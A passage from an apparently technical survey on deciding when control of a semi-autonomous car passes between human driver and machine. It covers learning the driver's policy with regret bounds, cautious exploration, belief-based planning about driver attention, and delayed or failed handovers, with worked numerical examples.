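θ means different things in different models of adherence, so a value estimated for one may be wrong for another. *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) lets θ depend on the state and the advice, and defines it as the total probability that the person takes the recommended action. Suppose the driver at the parked van would pull out with probability 0.7 without advice, the machine advises pulling out, and θ is 0.6. In the model of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, the driver pulls out with probability 0.6 + 0.4 ×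 0.7 = 0.88. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the probability is 0.6, which is lower than without advice. The machine in their model can also stay silent, and one version adds a penalty for each piece of advice, so the machine advises only when the benefit exceeds the penalty.

Ma, Bastianello and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Recommendations under Imperfect Human Compliance with Record-Level Differential Privacy*, make fewer assumptions about what happens when the person ignores the advice. They use a separate distribution over actions for each recommendation and estimate the resulting costs from past responses. In their car-following example, a driver told to accelerate at one rate may choose another, and the probabilities of the alternatives matter because their costs differ. But they tested the method on synthetic drivers in a single traffic situation, and they assume the response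 probabilities stay the same during data collection. That assumption would fail if a driver stopped trusting the system after one bad recommendation.

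## When the human policy has to be learned

A newly sold car has no records of its owner's driving, so the designer has no human policy to put into the recursion. Each trip then matters both for its own cost and for the records it adds. Learning algorithms for this problem compute a new switching policy before every trip, using the records of all earlier trips. Researchers judge them by their regret, the total extra expected cost compared with using the optimal switching policy from the start. The average extra cost per trip falls towards zero only if regret grows more slowly than the number of trips (sublinear regret).

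### How an estimate gets stuck

The obvious method is to estimate the human policy from the records, treat the estimate as exact and run backward induction. Suppose every trip ends at a parked van, with the machine in control until then. The machine always brakes, at a cost of 1. The driver pulls out with probability 0.7, at a cost of 0, brakes with probability 0.28, at a cost of 1, and clips the van with probability 0.02, at a cost of 10. The driver's expected cost is therefore 0.48, and the control and switching costs bring the total to 0.78. This is less than the machine's cost of 1, so a handover is worthwhile.

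Suppose the driver handles the first ten vans to provide data for an estimate, and clips one of them. The clip adds 1 to the driver's average cost, which makes the driver look worse than the machine whatever happened at the other nine vans. The planner then keeps the machine in control, so it gets no new data on the driver and the estimate never changes. This driver has an 18% chance of clipping at least one of the ten vans, in which case the car loses 0.22 at every later van. If the estimate is too favorable instead, the planner gives the driver control, and the mistake shows up in the costs, as it did in the three-step trip.

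Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, prove that whether this kind of learning fails depends on whether there is a "decoy", a false but possible model that favours the wrong option and correctly predicts that option's payoff. Once the learner settles on the wrong option, everything it observes agrees with the false model. In the van example, the decoy is the model in which the driver is clumsy. Under that model, leaving the machine in control is best and costs 1, which is its actual cost. They also show that, for any finite set of possible models, a decoy gives the learner some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever. Without a decoy, regret grows only logarithmically.

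A decoy can't exist if the machine's cost reveals the driver's, for example because the two are known to add up to a fixed number, but no such relationship holds for a car. Estimate-only learning can also succeed if situations vary enough and the model applies what it learns in one situation to others. But the recursion here uses a table with a separate record for each state, so a driver judged poor at handling vans can't improve that estimate by driving well elsewhere.

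### Planning for the best plausible driver

Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues avoid the trap with a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Before trip k, their algorithm does the following:

1. For each state s, count the steps N(s) on which the human acted there, and the number N(s,a) on which the human chose action a.
2. Estimate the human policy as p̂(a | s) = N(s,a)/N(s), or as equal probabilities if N(s) is zero.
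3. Form a confidence set around the estimate. It contains every distribution whose differences from p̂ add up to at most β(s) in absolute value, where β(s) = √( 14|A| log((k − 1)L|S|/δ) / max(1, N(s)) ).
4. Run backward induction with v_t(s,d) = min( q_M, min over p_H in the set of q_H ).
5. Drive the trip with the resulting switching policy and add the new records.

The designer chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the guarantee fails. The recursion differs from the one for a known policy only in the inner minimum in step 4, which selects the best driver consistent with the records. Backward induction still works because the confidence set, like the switching policy, has a separate entry for each state and step.

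The planner can find the inner minimum without a search. For each action, it adds the immediate cost to the expected cost of the rest of the trip. It then moves β/2 of probability to the action with the lowest total, taking it first from the action with the highest total, then from the next highest. The amount is β/2 because moving probability changes two entries, and both changes count towards β. For example, if the ten recorded vans consist of six pull-outs, three brakings and one clip, and β = 0.3, the planner can move 0.15. It takes 0.10 from clipping and 0.05 from braking.

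| Action | Cost | Estimated probability | Optimistic probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull out | 0 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Brake | 1 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Clip the van | 10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Expected cost** | | **1.30** | **0.25** |

With the 0.3 for control and switching, the driver now appears to cost 0.55, so the planner hands over at the next van and the record grows. (The formula that both versions of the paper print for this step can return probabilities that don't add up to 1. The pseudocode in the appendix of the journal version is correct.)

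The set shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of records. If the driver clips one van in ten and the records match that rate, the optimistic cost rises above the machine's after about 63 vans, and the machine keeps control. But the logarithm in β keeps growing with the number of trips, so the set slowly widens while the driver is idle, and the driver eventually gets control again.

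### How fast the regret grows

If the true human policy lies in the confidence set, the calculated cost is never above the true optimum, because the minimum is taken over candidates that include the true policy. The regret on a trip is therefore at most the trip's true expected cost minus the calculated cost. As with a mistaken human policy, only steps on which the human drives can add to this difference. If costs are scaled so that no step costs more than 1, each such step adds at most L times β(s).

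A large gap thus requires human driving in states with few records, and that driving supplies the missing records. Since β falls like 1/√N, the gaps in one state add up like 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N, which is about 2√N. Summing over states, Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(T) ≤ 13 L √( |S||A| T log(|S|T/δ) ),

where T = KL is the number of steps in K trips. The theorem leaves the constant open, and the 13 comes from its proof. Apart from the logarithm, the average loss per trip falls like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many trips.

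The bound describes how fast the loss shrinks with learning, but it is useless for predicting the loss itself. For a road with 256 states, three actions and nine steps, with δ = 0.05, it exceeds the largest possible loss until about 33 million trips. The confidence sets are also wide. After 1,000 such trips, a driver who picks the best action 70% of the time in some state still counts as perfect there unless the car has about 2,000 records of that state.

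Results in simulation were much better than that. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues ran 3,000 trips on the road with traffic everywhere and on a version with lighter traffic, and repeated each experiment 100 times. The optimistic algorithm had sublinear regret, while planning with the current estimate had linear regret. But when λ1 and λ2 were positive, the advantage appeared only after about 2,000 trips, because these penalties put the human in control less often and the records accumulate more slowly.

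### Learning the road as well

The analysis so far assumes that the designer knows how the road responds to each action. The 2022 version of the work drops this assumption too. Balazadeh and colleagues split each step into two layers. In the first, the choice of controller leads from the augmented state (s,d) to an intermediate state (s,a), which records the controller's action, and incurs the control and switching costs. In the second, the environment moves from (s,a) to the next state, and this transition incurs the environment cost.

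The algorithm, UCRL2-MC (for "multiple confidence sets"), keeps separate confidence sets for each layer. One group describes what each controller does in each state, and the other describes what happens after each action. Records from either controller improve the second group, because a left turn has the same consequences whichever controller makes it. The algorithm solves the inner problem twice, first for the next state after each action and then for each controller's actions.

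The natural competitor is UCRL2, a general-purpose learning algorithm that ignores actions. It only counts which state followed when a given controller acted. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two regret bounds for D controllers are

- UCRL2-MC: L|S|√(|A|T) + L√(|A||S||D|T)
- UCRL2: L|S|√(|D|T)

With one driver and one machine, the specialised algorithm has the worse bound whenever there are more than two actions. It has to learn the consequences of every action in every state, even though switching only requires estimating where each controller tends to take the car.

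The detail becomes useful with many cars. A manufacturer may want a personal switching policy for each of N drivers on similar roads. What UCRL2 learned with one driver is of little use for another, because its counts mix the driver's habits with the behaviour of the road. UCRL2-MC can pool the road data and learn only the drivers separately. The first term of its bound then grows like √N, while the whole UCRL2 bound grows like N. For a road with 1,875 states and two controllers per car, the UCRL2-MC bound divided by the UCRL2 bound is:

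| Actions | 1 car | 10 cars | 1,000 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.26 | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| 300 | 12.6 | 4.3 | 0.79 |

Two cars are enough to favour pooling with three actions, but with 300 steering angles it takes more than 400.

The simulation results are broadly consistent with this. With one simulated driver and one machine over 20,000 trips, UCRL2-MC and UCRL2 had comparable, sublinear regret. Using either controller alone gave linear regret, because a fixed choice loses the same amount on average on every trip. With ten drivers of different skill and 5,000 trips, UCRL2-MC with shared road data had much lower regret than ten separate copies of UCRL2.

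Balazadeh and colleagues also used RiverSwim, a standard test with six states in a row. Costs are close to 1 everywhere except at the right-hand end, where they are 0, so always moving right is best. Each team had two controllers, one moving right with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p, and control and switching added no cost. Sharing gave UCRL2-MC lower regret than UCRL2 for every number of teams from 3 to 10, and in a run with 100 teams. In single-team tests, UCRL2-MC's regret relative to UCRL2 worsened as the number of actions rose from 2 to 16. UCRL2-MC had lower regret than UCRL2 as the number of controllers in the team, |D|, grew. This also fits the bounds, because |D| affects only the smaller term in UCRL2-MC's bound.

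### When records are scarce or late

These results assume that every step of human driving produces a usable record before the next trip. Recent work on related problems shows that this assumption is important.

*Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) achieves regret of order √(T log N) for switching among N controllers, with a minimum time between switches. The regret grows slowly with N because the method updates its rating of every controller at each step, using estimates of the loss the idle ones would have incurred. A computer can calculate these estimates for a software controller, but not for a human driver whose policy is unknown.

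If the learner sees only the result of the option it chose, it can learn more slowly. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies one-off cases with a changing pool of experts. After T cases, its efficient algorithm has regret of order T^(2/3) in general, and of order √T under an extra condition on the learner's scores. For a million cases, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

In the queueing problem of *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the learner gets information about an expert only by deferring to them, and that information is delayed because each query waits in a queue. Exploratory queries also make other queries wait longer. The same delays would occur with a remote operator responsible for several cars, since testing the operator's skill on one car makes the others wait.

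### Experimenting on the driver

An optimistic algorithm hands control to the driver most readily where it has no record of their driving. In the van example, it takes about 63 vans to establish that a driver clips one in ten, and by then the driver has clipped about six. In the regret calculation, later gains from what was learned offset those collisions.

Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can burden the current user for the benefit of later ones, which may be unfair. A personal switching policy weakens this objection for the driver, because the same person benefits later, but not for the owner of the van.

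A more serious objection is that some harms can't be made up for later. The regret bounds assume that each trip starts afresh. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, points out that a car can't compensate for a deadly crash by driving more safely afterwards, and argues for pessimism when there is little evidence. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) explains that sublinear regret is too weak a goal here because the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average, has to go to zero. Suppose learning adds a crash risk of 0.001/√k on trip k. After a million trips, the average added risk per trip is two in a million, but the expected number of added crashes is two.

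In that work, the learner asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar states. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) similarly lets a learned controller drive until conditions look unfamiliar, then has an expert finish the trip. Its "switched regret" includes the cost after the handover. Both methods treat the human as the safe choice and the machine as the uncertain one, so they can't protect a car when the driver's behavior is unknown.

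The most direct way to be cautious about the driver is to replace the inner minimum with a maximum, which means planning for the worst driver the records allow. After the same ten vans, this moves 0.15 of probability from pulling out to clipping, and the driver's expected cost becomes 2.8. The machine therefore keeps control, and the estimate again stops improving because the driver adds no new records. A pessimistic planner would need records of about 465 vans before handing control even to the good driver, who clips only one van in fifty. Those records would have to come from elsewhere, such as ordinary manual driving.

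*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) combines the two attitudes in an algorithm that proposes an optimistic policy but checks it pessimistically. The algorithm uses the policy only if total performance so far, including the next run, would stay within a chosen percentage of a known baseline. Otherwise it runs the baseline. In the three-step trip, suppose the baseline is to use the machine throughout, at a cost of 3.24, and the tolerance is 10%. Each baseline trip then adds 0.324 to the allowance for exploration. If a handover might cost as much as 5.785, the car can try it after seven baseline trips.

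Garcelon and colleagues prove that even with this caution, regret still grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. With a finite horizon, the number of times the algorithm is forced to run the baseline grows only logarithmically. In a simulated inventory problem, their algorithm always respected the limit, while unrestricted UCRL2 broke it for a significant part of the early learning period.

The choice of baseline matters more for switching than in their setting, because trips with the machine in control build up the allowance but add no records of the driver. If the baseline is manual driving, the cautious trips also record how the driver behaves, except in the seconds just after a handover.

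An allowance saved over many trips still permits one very bad trip. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore applies the limit to the expected result of every run. Its StepMix algorithm mixes the baseline with the optimistic policy at each step, using as much of the optimistic policy as a pessimistic estimate permits. At the van, the pessimistic estimate of the cost of a handover after ten records is 3.1, including control and switching. If the expected cost may not exceed 1.2, the car can hand over with a probability of up to about 0.095. Li and colleagues prove that the main term of the regret is the same as without the limit. The extra term grows with the inverse square of the tolerance, so halving the tolerance quadruples it. They also show that the baseline can come from past data if there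 is enough of it.

Caution can add to regret. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies systems that must stay in each mode for some time before they can switch safely. Because the dynamics are unknown, learning errors make the system stay in a mode longer than necessary, and the regret bound has to include the regret this delay adds.

StepMix limits only an expected value, so for roughly one van in ten an untested driver still has full control and the full risk of a collision. It also needs a tolerance above zero. If the designer accepts no added risk, the car can't hand over to a driver without records, so those records have to exist before switching begins.

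## When the road or the driver cannot be fully observed

The car can use the table from backward induction only if it can identify the current state. Often it can't, even if all the probabilities in the model are right. A camera can't detect ice under fresh snow, and no sensor directly measures whether a driver with open eyes is thinking about the road.

### What can be hidden

If neither the driver nor the machine can see ice on the road, a handover adds no information, but it can still be worthwhile if one of them handles a skid better.

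In other cases the driver can observe something that the system can't. A driver who pulls out around a parked van only when the opposite lane is free has an average cost of 0.3, while a system that can't observe that lane does best to brake, at a cost of 1. The designer can model this by adding whether the lane is free to the state and letting only the human policy depend on it. The system can then also infer that the lane is free when the driver pulls out.

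The car may be able to use what the driver sees without handing over control. In the three-step trip, where each step of human control costs 0.5 and each switch costs 1, a handover at the van costs 1.8, which is worse than braking. Suppose instead that the machine can ask the driver whether the lane is free, and the driver always answers correctly and in time. The machine's cost then falls to 0.3 plus the cost of asking, so asking is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.7. *Modeling and Influencing Human Attentiveness in Autonomy-to-Human Perception Hand-offs*, by Pant, Thoravi Kumaravel and colleagues, calls this a perception hand-off, in which the person identifies an object, such as a half-hidden stop sign, while the machine keeps steering.

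The driver's condition can also be hidden. Attention and fatigue determine which human policy will apply after a handover, but *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) notes that a system can infer such mental states only to a limited extent, from behaviour or from physiological signals that are often weak.

### Replacing the state with a belief

An MDP with a hidden state is called a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). The car keeps a belief b, which gives each possible state s a probability b(s), and updates it after every step. Suppose controller x acts, and the car then receives an observation o, such as a camera reading. If O(o | s′) is the probability of that observation in state s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

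b′(s′) = O(o | s′) Σ_s P_x(s′ | s) b(s) / Pr(o | b, x).

The sum is the predicted probability of each new state, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation is likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen (2022), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics*, explain that the belief is a sufficient statistic of the history, meaning that past observations add nothing to it that would help a decision. It can therefore take the place of the state in the recursion:

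v_t(b,d) = min over x of [ λ1 · 1{x = H} + λ2 · 1{x ≠ d} + Σ_s b(s) C_x(s) + Σ_o Pr(o | b, x) v_{t+1}(b′, x) ], with v_L = 0.

The expected cost of the current step is now an average over the states the car might be in. The future cost is an average over the observations it might receive, each of which leads to a different belief. The previous controller d is always known and still appears only in the switching cost, so the no-switch band runs from −λ2 to λ2 as before. Only the human advantage changes, because it now depends on the belief.

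### A driver who may be distracted

Suppose the three-step trip starts on a clear road with the machine in control, and the driver is either attentive throughout, with a clear-road cost of 0, or distracted throughout, with a clear-road cost of 1. The earlier calculations still show that handing control to the driver and taking it back in traffic costs 3.075 if the driver is attentive and 5.785 if the driver is distracted. Keeping the machine in control costs 3.24.

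If the car learns nothing about the driver on the way, and b is its belief that the driver is attentive, the handover plan costs

3.075b + 5.785(1 − b) = 5.785 − 2.71b.

This is below 3.24 only if b is above about 0.94. The threshold is so high because a handover to an attentive driver saves 0.165, while a handover to a distracted one loses 2.545.

Handing over control to test the driver doesn't help much on such a short trip. Suppose the first step of human driving shows whether the driver is attentive. The car can then take control back from a distracted driver, but this adds a second switching cost to that of the handover. The expected cost with a distracted driver falls only from 5.785 to 5.74, and the probability that the driver is attentive must still be about 0.94 to justify a handover.

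### What a driver monitor is worth

A monitor that checks the driver before the trip lets the car hand over only when doing so is the right choice. At a belief of 0.9, the car without a monitor stays with the machine, at a cost of 3.24. A perfect monitor lowers the expected cost by about 0.15, to 0.9 × 3.075 + 0.1 × 3.24 = 3.09.

Real monitors make mistakes. Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, trained a system that combines three camera views of the driver's head, hands and posture. On driving-simulator data, it classified drivers' readiness to take over with up to 95.8% accuracy. Suppose a monitor is right 95.8% of the time with attentive and distracted drivers alike. If the belief that the driver is attentive starts at 0.9, a reading of "attentive" raises it to 0.995, and a reading of "distracted" lowers it to 0.28. The table gives the expected saving from one reading.

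| Belief before the reading | Perfect monitor | Monitor that is right 95.8% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

A reading is worth most when the car's belief that the driver is attentive is near the threshold for handing over, which is 0.94. At a belief of 0.99 the car would hand over without a reading, and a reading seldom changes that. At 0.3 even a reading of "attentive" from the imperfect monitor leaves the belief below the threshold, so the decision stays the same. Even a perfect monitor is never worth more than about 0.155 on this trip, which limits what a designer should pay for one.

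Overall accuracy is also the wrong way to judge a monitor, because mistaking a distracted driver for an attentive one can lose 2.545, about 15 times as much as the opposite mistake. A monitor for this trip should therefore report "attentive" only on strong evidence, even if that lowers its accuracy.

Readings also go out of date. If an attentive driver loses attention with probability 0.05 at each step while the machine drives, and doesn't regain it, the belief of 0.995 that the driver is attentive falls to 0.945 after one step and 0.898 after two, which is too low for a handover.

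The initial belief that the driver is ready, before any reading, also matters. *When Context Dominates* (2026) gives a reason not to set it high just because the driver has nothing to do but watch the road. In its experiments, a workload questionnaire, skin conductance and a measure of brain activity all suggested that passive monitoring itself demands attention. A driver with no other task is therefore not necessarily calm and ready, and the study suggests that a light, structured task might make readiness more consistent.

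A label such as "attentive" also leaves out much of what the recursion needs. *Driver-WM* (2026) notes that two drivers with the same predicted takeover time can behave very differently: one may regain control smoothly while the other hesitates or overcorrects. It also argues that a monitor shows whether a driver is attentive now but not how the driver will respond to the car's next manoeuvre. Its model therefore predicts posture, hand movements and attention from the traffic outside. A hidden driver state is useful for switching only if the designer knows the human policy for that state.

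### Why exact solutions become hard

The car's belief about one driver is a single number between 0 and 1, so no finite table can list every possible belief. The recursion avoids this problem because its values have a simple shape. In the example, the value at t = 0 is the lower of two straight lines, 5.785 − 2.71b for a handover and 3.24 for the machine. Lauri and colleagues explain that with any finite horizon the value is made of such straight pieces, or of flat pieces in more dimensions when there are more states. The computer can therefore store the pieces instead of a separate value for every belief.

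The number of pieces can grow very quickly as the trip gets longer. Each piece stands for a plan for what to do after every possible observation. If there are two possible observations and n plans for the rest of the trip, a step added at the start can be followed by n² combinations of those plans, and the choice between H and M doubles that. A one-step trip has two plans, and trips of two, three, four and five steps have 8, 128, 32,768 and more than two billion. The computer can discard the many plans that are never the best at any belief, but Lauri and colleagues still recommend exact methods only for problems with up to a few dozen states.

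No general method is likely to avoid this growth. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) cites the result that finite-horizon POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. By contrast, backward induction with a visible state takes only 2L|S|² multiplications.

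The difficulty depends on how many variables are hidden. If the only hidden variable is whether the driver is attentive, the belief is a single probability, and the designer can divide its range into a thousand small intervals and get a good approximation from an ordinary table. With 20 hidden yes-or-no variables, the belief is a list of about a million probabilities, and the table would be too large to compute.

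Another simplification is to let the rule depend only on the monitor's latest reading instead of the whole belief. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) models the driver's true mode and the system's estimate of it as a pair that changes over time, and includes the rate at which the system misclassifies a new mode, so a controller that acts on the estimate can allow for its errors. But a rule that uses only the latest reading treats the first "attentive" reading after a long run of "distracted" ones the same as the tenth "attentive" reading in a row.

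### A road whose risk is only partly visible

Van Wyk, Khojandi and Masoud (2020), in *Optimal switching policy between driving entities in semi-autonomous vehicles*, apply the belief version to road conditions. Bright light, heavy rain and poor signs can make the human the safer driver, but their model also includes the risk of switching, because a human who has not been driving is "out of the loop" for a short time. The model counts only safety costs, so the switching cost represents only the higher chance of an accident.

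Their first model is an MDP for choosing who should drive as the road and weather change. The second is a POMDP in which the car has only partial information about the risk immediately ahead. Van Wyk's (2019) dissertation, *Real-Time Prediction and Decision Making in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, solves the POMDP with A3C, a deep reinforcement learning method in which a neural network learns a policy by trial and error.

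For the case with full information, the dissertation compares the optimal policy with leaving one party in charge throughout, using 25 sample trips and several assumptions about accident rates and how quickly conditions change. The optimal policy had the lower expected cost. Optimal switching can never do worse than either party alone, so the comparison mainly measures the size of the benefit under the assumed accident rates. A trained network has no such guarantee, so the dissertation also compares the learned policy with simple benchmarks and calculates its cost under different degrees of observability.

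Van Wyk and colleagues also examine what happens when the human or the machine misjudges how risky the road is. They propose the framework as a policy tool for identifying what makes a region suitable for level four autonomy, in which a car can drive within set conditions without needing a human to step in.

### Planning as if the answer were on its way

A popular shortcut called QMDP first solves the problem as if the state were visible. It then averages the cost of each choice over the current belief and picks the choice with the lowest average. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this amounts to assuming that all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. The calculated cost is therefore never above the true optimum.

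The assumption does most harm when the car could check on the driver. Take the three-step trip with a fourth step added at the beginning, again starting on a clear road with the machine in control. While the machine drives the first step, the car can ask the driver a question. Asking costs 0.05 and shows by the next step whether the driver is attentive. Without the question, the car learns nothing. At a belief of 0.8, the costs are:

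| Choice at the first step | QMDP's estimate | True expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over | 4.54 | 4.64 |
| Keep the machine, ask nothing | 4.28 | 4.40 |
| Keep the machine, ask the question | 4.33 | 4.33 |

QMDP keeps the machine in control without asking about the driver's condition, because it assumes that the car will know this at the next step anyway. At the next step the belief is still 0.8, which is too low for a handover, so the machine drives to the end. Asking would have saved 0.12 before subtracting the penalty for asking and 0.07 after, but QMDP does not ask if there is any penalty.

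*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) describes a general weakness of planners that solve a fully observable version of a partially observable problem. These planners assign no value to actions whose only benefit is information. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) makes the same criticism of QMDP.

QMDP can still do well if information arrives without any action to gather it. Sunberg and Kochenderfer simulated a car that had to make three quick lane changes on a motorway among drivers with hidden traits, such as aggressiveness. Their belief-based planner matched QMDP in some tests and outperformed it in others. It gained more over planners that didn't infer the traits, typically halving the rate of unsafe situations or raising the success rate by 50%. A car can learn about other drivers by watching them drive, but it can't learn about its own driver this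 way while the machine is steering.

### Messages to the driver

Wray and colleagues use a POMDP for the seconds in which a car tries to transfer control. Wray (2019), in *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy*, sets out the model in full:

- **State.** The time left, the person's condition, the last message and the time since the car sent it. Three further states record whether the attempt succeeded, failed or ended early.
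- **Choices.** At each step the car sends a message, stays silent or gives up and pulls over.
- **Observations.** A noisy sensor, such as an eye tracker, gives a clue to the person's condition. The car knows everything else in the state exactly.
- **Costs.** Each message has a cost, which can depend on the person's condition and the time since the last message. Silence costs almost nothing, while failing or giving up too early carries a large penalty.

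Messages differ in how well they work and how much they annoy the driver. A continuous alarm gets attention but is unpleasant, while a blinking light is gentler but easier to miss. Which one is worth sending depends on the car's estimate of the driver's condition and on the time left. Messages also change the driver's condition, so one sent now can make the next more effective.

A separate planner chooses the route and the roads on which to attempt a transfer. It uses only the probabilities that the message model gives for each possible outcome. Including every detail of the transfer in the route planner would have multiplied the number of states by 387, even on the smallest map.

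Wray tested the combination on road maps of ten US cities, with 100 simulated trials in each. The driver alone always reached the destination, but the machine alone could do so in only three cities, because it couldn't drive on every road. Together they reached it in all ten. On the roads it could handle, the machine drove for about half of the time on average, with a range from none in Seattle to 95% in Boston. Trips took an average of 150 seconds, about 8% longer than the 139 seconds with the driver alone.

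These results show that planning transfers along a route can work, but they provide little evidence about the value of watching the driver, because no test removed the sensor or made it less accurate. The model also starts every transfer with the same belief, which gives equal probability to each of the driver's possible conditions. The route planner therefore uses the same chance of success whether the driver has been asleep for ten minutes or watching the road. In the three-step trip, by contrast, the choice to attempt a handover depends on the current belief.

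### Questions that change the answer

A question can raise a driver's attention as well as measure it. Pant and colleagues built a POMDP in which attention is hidden and the car can ask about an object it has already identified. They estimated the model's probabilities from a browser game in which 39 people labelled objects on a road, with four seconds for each answer. For part of the game, the players were also distracted with mental arithmetic. When they were distracted, an earlier question made their next answer about 7% faster, or roughly 150 milliseconds. In simulations with the fitted model, a learned policy for asking questions raised the rate of correct answers by about 5.5% and asked fewer questions than the other policies tested.

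The effect is small next to the several seconds that drivers need to settle after a takeover, and nobody in the game had to steer. The improvement in correct answers also comes from simulated people. But the study supports treating a question as an action that changes the driver's attention, which belongs in the transition probabilities, and produces an answer, which belongs in the observations.

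The two effects can be hard to separate. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) describes a car that asks its driver to pause a film and look at roadworks ahead. The driver glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may show understanding or mere compliance, and the reply may show only trust in the car. Feng distinguishes four things that develop at different rates: looking at the road, understanding it, intending to act and being able to control the car. On Feng's account, a question is worthwhile only if the improvement in the driving decision outweighs the attention and time the question takes.

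A prompted glance is also weaker evidence than a spontaneous one. Suppose that 90% of attentive drivers look up at the roadworks unasked, but only 20% of distracted ones do. A glance then raises the belief that the driver is attentive from 0.9 to 0.98, which is enough for a handover in the three-step trip. If the car asks first, perhaps 60% of distracted drivers look up too, and a glance raises the belief only to 0.93, which is not enough. A monitor trained on spontaneous glances would compute 0.98 in both cases, so the car would hand over after a prompted glance when it should not.

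## Handovers that take time, fail or are overruled

The switching table assigns a controller to every step, and the calculations so far assume that this controller acts. In practice, a car can only ask its driver to take over. The driver may need several seconds, may not respond at all, or may grab the wheel when the table assigns control to M. Backward induction can handle these cases if the state records any open request and the transition probabilities describe how people respond to requests.

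### Adding a countdown

Suppose the driver takes the wheel k steps after a request and the machine drives until then. "M in control" now covers two different situations, because a driver may or may not be on the way. Write M_j for the situation in which the machine is driving and the driver will take over after j more steps, with M_0 meaning the same as H. If E_M is the average over next states when the machine drives, the values with the machine in control are

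v_t(s, M) = C_M(s) + min( E_M v_{t+1}(s′, M), λ2 + E_M v_{t+1}(s′, M_{k−1}) )

v_t(s, M_j) = C_M(s) + E_M v_{t+1}(s′, M_{j−1}), for j ≥ 1.

The first line is the choice between carrying on and sending a request. The second line involves no choice because the countdown is already running. The second part of the state can take k + 1 values, so if a driver needs eight one-second steps to take over, the number of augmented states rises from 2|S| to 9|S|.

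In the three-step trip, one step of delay is enough to change the decision. On a clear road at t = 0, the request costs 1 and the machine's own step costs another 1. The driver then has control at t = 1, whatever the road looks like by then:

1 + 1 + 0.9 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 4.5 = 3.575

Keeping the machine in control costs 3.24. A handover without the delay lowers that cost by 0.165, but the delay makes it 0.335 higher than keeping the machine. Even if the car could cancel the request without penalty whenever traffic appeared, handing over would still cost more, at 3.475. A delayed handover can be worthwhile on longer trips. On a clear road, a handover with one step of delay is worthwhile when at least five steps remain, compared with three for an instant one.

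A slow takeback is similarly harmful. The original handover was worthwhile only because the machine could take over again as soon as traffic appeared. If the handover is instant but the takeback takes one step, the option to take control back is worth nothing on this trip, and the handover loses 3.46, the same as a permanent one.

Mouaddib and colleagues model the countdown to a handover as a level of human attention. The level can rise by only one at a time, and the person can take control only at the highest level. They assume that the machine can resume control at any moment. Unlike a plain countdown, an attention level can stop partway. A car approaching a difficult junction could raise the driver's attention to one level below the top and hold it there, which incurs a penalty for using the driver's attention but shortens any later handover to one step. Each change of level has a probability,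 so the model also covers operators who refuse a request or are too busy to answer it. The researchers tried the method with a mobile robot that drove itself in open areas and asked an operator for help in cluttered ones, but they report no comparison with a simpler rule.

### Requests that may fail

Now suppose that a request takes effect at once or not at all. It costs h either way and succeeds with probability p. If it fails, the machine drives the step. Let Q_H and Q_M be the two expected costs that the human advantage compares, so that D = Q_M − Q_H. Asking has an expected cost of

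h + p Q_H + (1 − p) Q_M,

and not asking costs Q_M. Asking is at least as good if pD ≥ h, which gives the rule

ask if D ≥ h/p.

A driver who responds half the time must therefore offer twice the advantage of one who always responds. In the three-step trip, with h = 1 and a human advantage of 1.165 at the start, the response probability p must be at least 1/1.165, or about 0.86.

The required probability falls as the trip gets longer, because a successful handover has more steps in which to pay off. For a clear road with the machine in control, and with the same p and h for every request, it is:

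| Steps remaining | Lowest p at which asking pays |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.38 |

Unreliable handovers also raise the human advantage. If the car would request a handover again at the next step, arriving there with the machine in control is worse by h + (1 − p)D than arriving with the driver in control, where D is the human advantage at that next step. With reliable handovers the difference would be only h, so unreliable ones give more reason to keep the driver in control once the driver has it. The designer doesn't have to correct for this separately, because the recursion computes D from values that already include the failures.

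The rule depends on h being due even when nobody responds. If the only cost is the driver's effort in taking over, a failed request is free, and asking pays whenever D ≥ λ2, however small p is. Most systems probably lie in between. With a cost r for the request and a further cost λ2 if control changes, the same algebra gives

ask if D ≥ λ2 + r/p.

If the alert costs 0.2 and the change of control costs 0.8, a success probability of 0.55 is enough to justify a request in the three-step trip, compared with 0.86 when the full cost of 1 is incurred at the request. A designer who measures only the total cost of successful handovers can't tell these cases apart.

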